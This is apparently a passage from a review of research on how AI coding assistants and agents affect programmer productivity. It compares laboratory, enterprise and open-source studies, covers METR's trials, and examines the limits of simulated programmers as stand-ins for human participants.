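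| Setting | Studies | Average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Enterprise | 3 | 0.19 | 0.448 |
| Open source | 4 | 0.01 | 0.975 |

Given the spread of task times in RealHumanEval, an effect of 0.73 standard deviations is 112 seconds, or 28% of the control group's time. An effect of 0.19 standard deviations would be 29 seconds, or 7%.

One reason for the difference is probably that laboratory tasks are unlike programmers' own work. A laboratory task is short and self-contained, and the participant knows no more about it than the model does. At work, programmers know things about their code that are not in the prompt, and have to meet other people's standards. The METR trial is an extreme case, because its developers had spent years on their projects.

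The studies also differ in quality and in how they measure productivity. Those with a lower risk of bias found smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). If laboratory studies are on average less careful, their methods explain some of the gap between laboratory and enterprise results. The enterprise figure rests on three studies, and its p-value implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so AI could have helped nearly as much in companies as in the laboratory. The table is good evidence that laboratory results don't automatically carry over to companies, but it is weak evidence that AI has no effect there. All the studies were published by 2025, so we can learn little from them about current agents.

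### Counting output

Companies can measure a code model's effect by counting the tasks their developers finish instead of timing them. In three field experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, companies gave a random subset of their developers access to GitHub Copilot for their real work. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests. These experiments were far larger than METR's.

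The experiments do not all agree. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, note that neither an earlier paper by Cui's team nor *Dear Diary*, a trial at Microsoft, found a significant change in merged pull requests. Developers differ so much in how many pull requests they merge that an experiment can easily miss a gain of 10% or 20% unless it has thousands of participants.

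Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's introduction of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Microsoft did not assign the tools at random, so the researchers had to estimate how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without them. They divided engineers who used neither tool into ten groups and fitted a model that predicted the adopters' daily output from that of these groups over the 461 days before the rollout. They then used the model to predict the adopters' output over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

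As a check, they pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025 and estimated a change of −1.1%, close to the zero expected when nothing has happened. This check can't rule out that the early adopters happened to have a busy start to 2026 for other reasons. The gain lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. All the engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is what the command-line agents added to that.

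The researchers then compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Part of the difference probably comes from how much time engineers had to code, since in a week full of meetings they would use an agent less and also merge fewer pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat these figures as an association because heavy-use weeks may also contain easier tasks.

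Even a real increase in pull requests need not mean that developers get more done. A developer who used to submit a feature and its tests together may let an agent submit them separately, which doubles the count without adding anything. Agents also make it easy to do minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work. The difference in lines could be chance (p = 0.16), but anyone counting only lines would have reported a large gain. METR's design avoids inflated counts because developers fix the list of tasks before the coin flip, although they could still do more on a task than they had planned.

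Extra code also needs review by other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study that similarly found that developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software.

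METR's times include the developer's own corrections after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without (the difference was not significant), but not the reviewer's time. If AI saves the developer ten minutes but adds fifteen minutes to a colleague's review, METR's method records a gain even though the team has lost five minutes.

### Losing control of the model

RealHumanEval assigned each participant a model. METR's trial randomised only whether developers could use AI, and developers chose the model themselves. In the labelled recordings, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 25% of tasks, the same model without it on 34%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%, and GPT-4o on 11%. Comparing task times across these models would not show which one helped most, because developers may have saved the thinking mode for their hardest problems, which would make the strongest option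 look the slowest.

Microsoft's figures have the same weakness. In weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI, they merged 24.9% more pull requests than in weeks without an agent, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. Claude Code generally ranked higher in public comparisons at the time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fitted better into the way Microsoft works, since Microsoft owns GitHub. They also note that they are Microsoft employees. Without random assignment to the tools, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tools themselves.

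An experimenter who controls programmers' tools can assign them models while they do their own work. Google did this by switching the version of Gemini behind its engineers' editors. METR could likewise have randomly assigned each task to one of two models, and fewer developers would have refused. But this design is expensive, and comparing two models usually takes even more data than comparing a model with none. The developers in the first trial worked for about 490 hours, which cost roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. With 246 tasks, METR could reliably detect a time saving of about 20%. Detecting a 10% saving would take around 1,100 tasks and $330,000.

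METR has instead gone back to a set task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, chosen at random. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (giving it further training) run faster. Only active human time counted, not time spent waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

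This design avoids most of the problems in METR's follow-up. Participants can't hold back tasks, nobody has to give up AI, and running several agents at once doesn't distort the measurement. A program can also nearly always be made a little faster, so strong participants don't run out of improvements to make. But the 1.8 comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, which an agent can work on by trying many changes and keeping those that help. On a vague feature request in a large old project, the gap between the two models could be much smaller or larger.

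## Simulated programmers in place of participants

METR's pilot took eight hours of each participant's time to compare two models, and every further model would need more participants. Researchers can instead have a language model play the programmer. They give it a task, let it converse with the model under test, and score the resulting code. They can repeat the experiment on the day a new model appears, at about the cost of a benchmark.

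In *Simulating Iterative Human-AI Interaction in Programming with LLMs*, Mozannar and colleagues proposed using simulated programmers in place of participants to study autocomplete. A second language model played a programmer receiving inline suggestions, in a simulation based on studies of how people program with such tools. In 2024 they offered RealHumanEval's logs as training data for simulators, but wrote that a simulator should reproduce the trends their study had found with people before anyone uses it as a benchmark.

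### One simulated conversation

Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, turned three static benchmarks of Python problems into conversations. One problem asks how long a passenger in a given seat waits for lunch while two flight attendants serve the plane. The full text specifies how fast they work, how they move between rows and in which order they serve the seats. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet shorten each problem to one sentence, which left out most of such details. The conversation then went like this:

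1. The code model, which is the one under test, receives the sentence and writes a program.
2. If the program is correct, the conversation ends.
3. Otherwise the user model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes feedback. It has the full problem and a correct solution, and its instructions forbid it to give the solution away. It might point out that the program serves the seats in the wrong order.
4. The code model receives the sentence, its last program and the latest feedback, but nothing from earlier rounds, and tries again. After five rounds the conversation ends.

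The user model gave feedback in one of four forms. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over ten code models.

| What the code model received | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short version, only its own criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Short version, feedback of one sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Short version, feedback of one paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
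| Short version, corrections to the code | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Short version, reworded with more detail | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

Feedback made up for most of the missing detail. On APPS and ClassEval, the models did better with a vague request and corrections to their code than with the full problem. This is possible because the simulated user has the correct solution, which a real programmer who needed an assistant would not have.

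Some models, mostly the weaker ones, moved by up to four places out of ten between the static ranking and the interactive ones. Part of this may be noise, since the LiveCodeBench sample had only 70 problems. Pan and colleagues built their simulated user to study how models react to feedback, and they warn against treating it as an approximation of real users.

Real users also make mistakes about what they want. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes an assistant that proposes test cases and asks whether they match the user's intention. The simulated user answered by running the reference solution, so it was always right. In the accompanying user study, people made mistakes, especially on edge cases. For `sum_product`, the simulated user would always answer correctly that an empty list should return 0 and 1, but a person might well say 0 and 0.

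### Replaying recorded sessions

Newer simulators start from recordings of programmers working with coding agents. Sending the recorded messages to a new agent in their original order doesn't work, because the new agent may act differently from the recorded one. For example, "undo that commit" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

In *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the programmer and decides when to speak to the agent. The tasks come from 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, and each includes a list of what the programmer asked for and under what conditions. After every turn by the agent, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. A separate model scores the final code against a fixed list of goals.

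The researchers also counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and needed 2.17. A static benchmark can't measure corrections, but across the seven models the number of corrections had a correlation of −0.92 with the share of tasks solved, so it added little to the ranking.

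To test the simulator, Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real programmer and one with the simulated one, and asked which was real. They chose the simulated session 46% of the time, with a confidence interval from 40.5% to 51.6%. That interval includes 50%, so they may have been guessing. The result is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulator worked from the real programmer's own requests, which probably helped its messages sound real. A convincing message can also come at the wrong moment or approve work that the programmer would have rejected.

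Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, found that in 96% of replays, SWE-Together's simulator let the agent carry on at least once where the real programmer had stepped in. When the agent left the recorded path, the simulator's script usually contained no message that fitted.

Their own simulator replaces the script with a list of the programmer's intentions. Each intention has criteria for when it is satisfied; for example, a bug fix must not skip the failing test. Some also have a condition for when they come up; for example, a feature must exist before the programmer asks for tests of it. After each turn, a language model checks the agent's work against the list, updates the list, and writes a reply in the programmer's style. The session ends when every intention is satisfied or given up, or when nothing has changed for several turns.

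Kim and colleagues then replayed 89 sessions with two copies of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real programmer had objected to and the other told to avoid them. If the simulated programmer objects to the same things as the real one, the second agent should score better. With SWE-WhatIf as the simulator, the second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean the simulator didn't distinguish between the agents. With SWE-Together's simulator it won 55.6%, which could be chance. SWE-WhatIf is the better of the two but still far from reliable, since in 52% of its replays the simulated programmer asked for work that the real one had never requested.

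Sixteen users of coding agents read replays of their own sessions and judged that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

GitHub tests autocomplete by replaying recordings, without simulating a programmer. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), its software restores the files to a recorded moment, gets a suggestion from the new model and compares it with suggestions that people have rated. This tests one suggestion at a time and can't show what the programmer would have typed next. The developers distinguish these results from those of online experiments.

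### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

The largest direct comparisons come from outside programming. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a maths problem with a model as tutor, or wrote a document with its help, and then rated the model. They then had GPT-4o simulate the same people. When GPT-4o had only basic information, such as the person's goal, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge or preferences and their writing style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human ratings.

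Each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce. If a bad tutor had left someone confused, the profile may have recorded that confusion and helped the simulator give the same low rating. The method also requires a real conversation with each person first. The correlations were calculated from 27 groups of conversations, so the correlation of 0.77 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89.

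Results from customer service are less favourable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent serving them completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to give all the necessary details at once and to complain less when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

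When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

Simulations don't always overestimate the agent's success. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the shop tasks from the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance explains part of the first gap, because the researchers chose tasks the agent had just failed five times, but it can't explain the second.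 Because the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real success was 13 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 19 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

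None of these three studies involved programming, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to it. Programming could be less sensitive to the choice of simulator, since code passes or fails its tests regardless of the tone of the request. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found some support for this when they trained chat assistants with different simulators. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a model told to play a user showed no detectable gain over the untrained assistant (it won 51% of comparisons), while one trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages showed a clear gain (58%). But in an automatic test broken down by subject area, the two trained assistants did not differ significantly on coding.

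Simulated users can be too helpful in programming tasks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) studied sessions in which people had agents make things such as web apps and games. In one session, the real user complained that an on-screen overlay wasn't updating, while a simulated user in the same project told the agent which function calls were wrong and how to fix them. This simulator, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. An agent that is bad at finding its own bugs would look better with such a user than with most real ones.

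### What simulation can replace

Simulated users are well suited to testing how a model handles feedback, vague requests and requirements that come up late, because these tests depend mainly on the text the model receives. They also make it possible to test many models on many tasks, which would be very expensive with human participants. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes long coding sessions in which GLM-5.2 works with one of 13 assistants, playing a non-coder, a product manager, a new developer or a software architect. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* uses simulated users to ask 3,286 questions from real software projects. The leading models it tested resolved at most 16.5% of the recent questions, although they had answered 70% to 83% of Stack Overflow questions correctly.

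But a simulated session can't show how much time a programmer saves. A language model replies in seconds whether it receives three lines of code or three hundred, so the length of the session depends mostly on the computers. Researchers could use recordings of people to add typical human times for each step, such as 15 seconds to check a suggestion, but those people would have been working with older models. If a new model writes code that is easier to check, the added times would not reflect the improvement the researchers want to measure.

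Effort is just as hard to simulate. Kim and colleagues approximate it by counting messages, and adjust the share of goals met, s, accordingly:

$$\text{score}=s\times\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here n is the number of messages that the real or simulated programmer sends after the opening request. Suppose the real programmer sent 19. An agent that meets all the goals after 19 messages scores 100%. An agent that meets 30% of them and then gets stuck, so that the simulated programmer gives up after four messages, scores 30% × 20/5 = 120%. Counting messages also gives a correction that took a second to write the same weight as one that took twenty minutes of reading. Kim and colleagues point out that their simulated programmer reads every command the agent runs, while a real one may skim, and that the simulated programmer never edits files or runs tests.

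Studies with simulated programmers also can't measure how much people learn from a model's help. A person who gets help with a running total may remember `cumsum()` the next day, but the model that plays the programmer already knew the function.

### Testing a simulator against people

Mozannar and colleagues asked for a test that is simple in principle. Researchers run the simulator with each model from a finished human study, using the same tasks, and check whether the simulator and the human study rank the models alike.

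RealHumanEval is a poor basis for testing simulated programmers. Only three of its models had both autocomplete and chat arms, so a simulator could easily match their order by luck. Their HumanEval scores give the same order, so a match would not show that the simulator provides information that the benchmark doesn't. Acceptance rates reverse the order of the two CodeLlama models, but that could be chance, so a simulator shouldn't have to reproduce it.

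Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran the test with nine agents and six simulators. For the human ranking, they used real users' reactions in about 1,000 separate sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the agents two at a time:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator reached a τ of 0.67, so it got 30 pairs right and 6 wrong. The simulator with the highest overall score, which also reproduced users' general behaviour best, reached only 0.44, with 10 pairs wrong. Even the 0.67 may be too high, because the same language model classified the reactions of real and simulated users. If it misclassified reactions to a particular agent in both groups, the two rankings could look more alike than they are.

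Kim and colleagues used SWE-WhatIf to rank five models and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with coding agents. The two rankings disagreed on one of the ten pairs of models, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80. SWE-Together's published ranking disagreed with Agent Arena on two pairs. A random order of five models would match Agent Arena as well as SWE-WhatIf did about 4% of the time, so there is probably some real agreement, but a difference of one pair can't show which simulator is better.

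Measures of how realistic a simulator seems cannot replace comparing rankings. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and checked whether four existing sets of quality measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. No set detected more than six faults. All four missed a simulated user instructed to favour one agent, although the instruction changed the agents' ranking.

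For new models, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare all the agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. In a study of programming speed, this check would need a fairly large number of people, because a few dozen per model would rarely be enough to show that the simulator had ranked two similar models wrongly.
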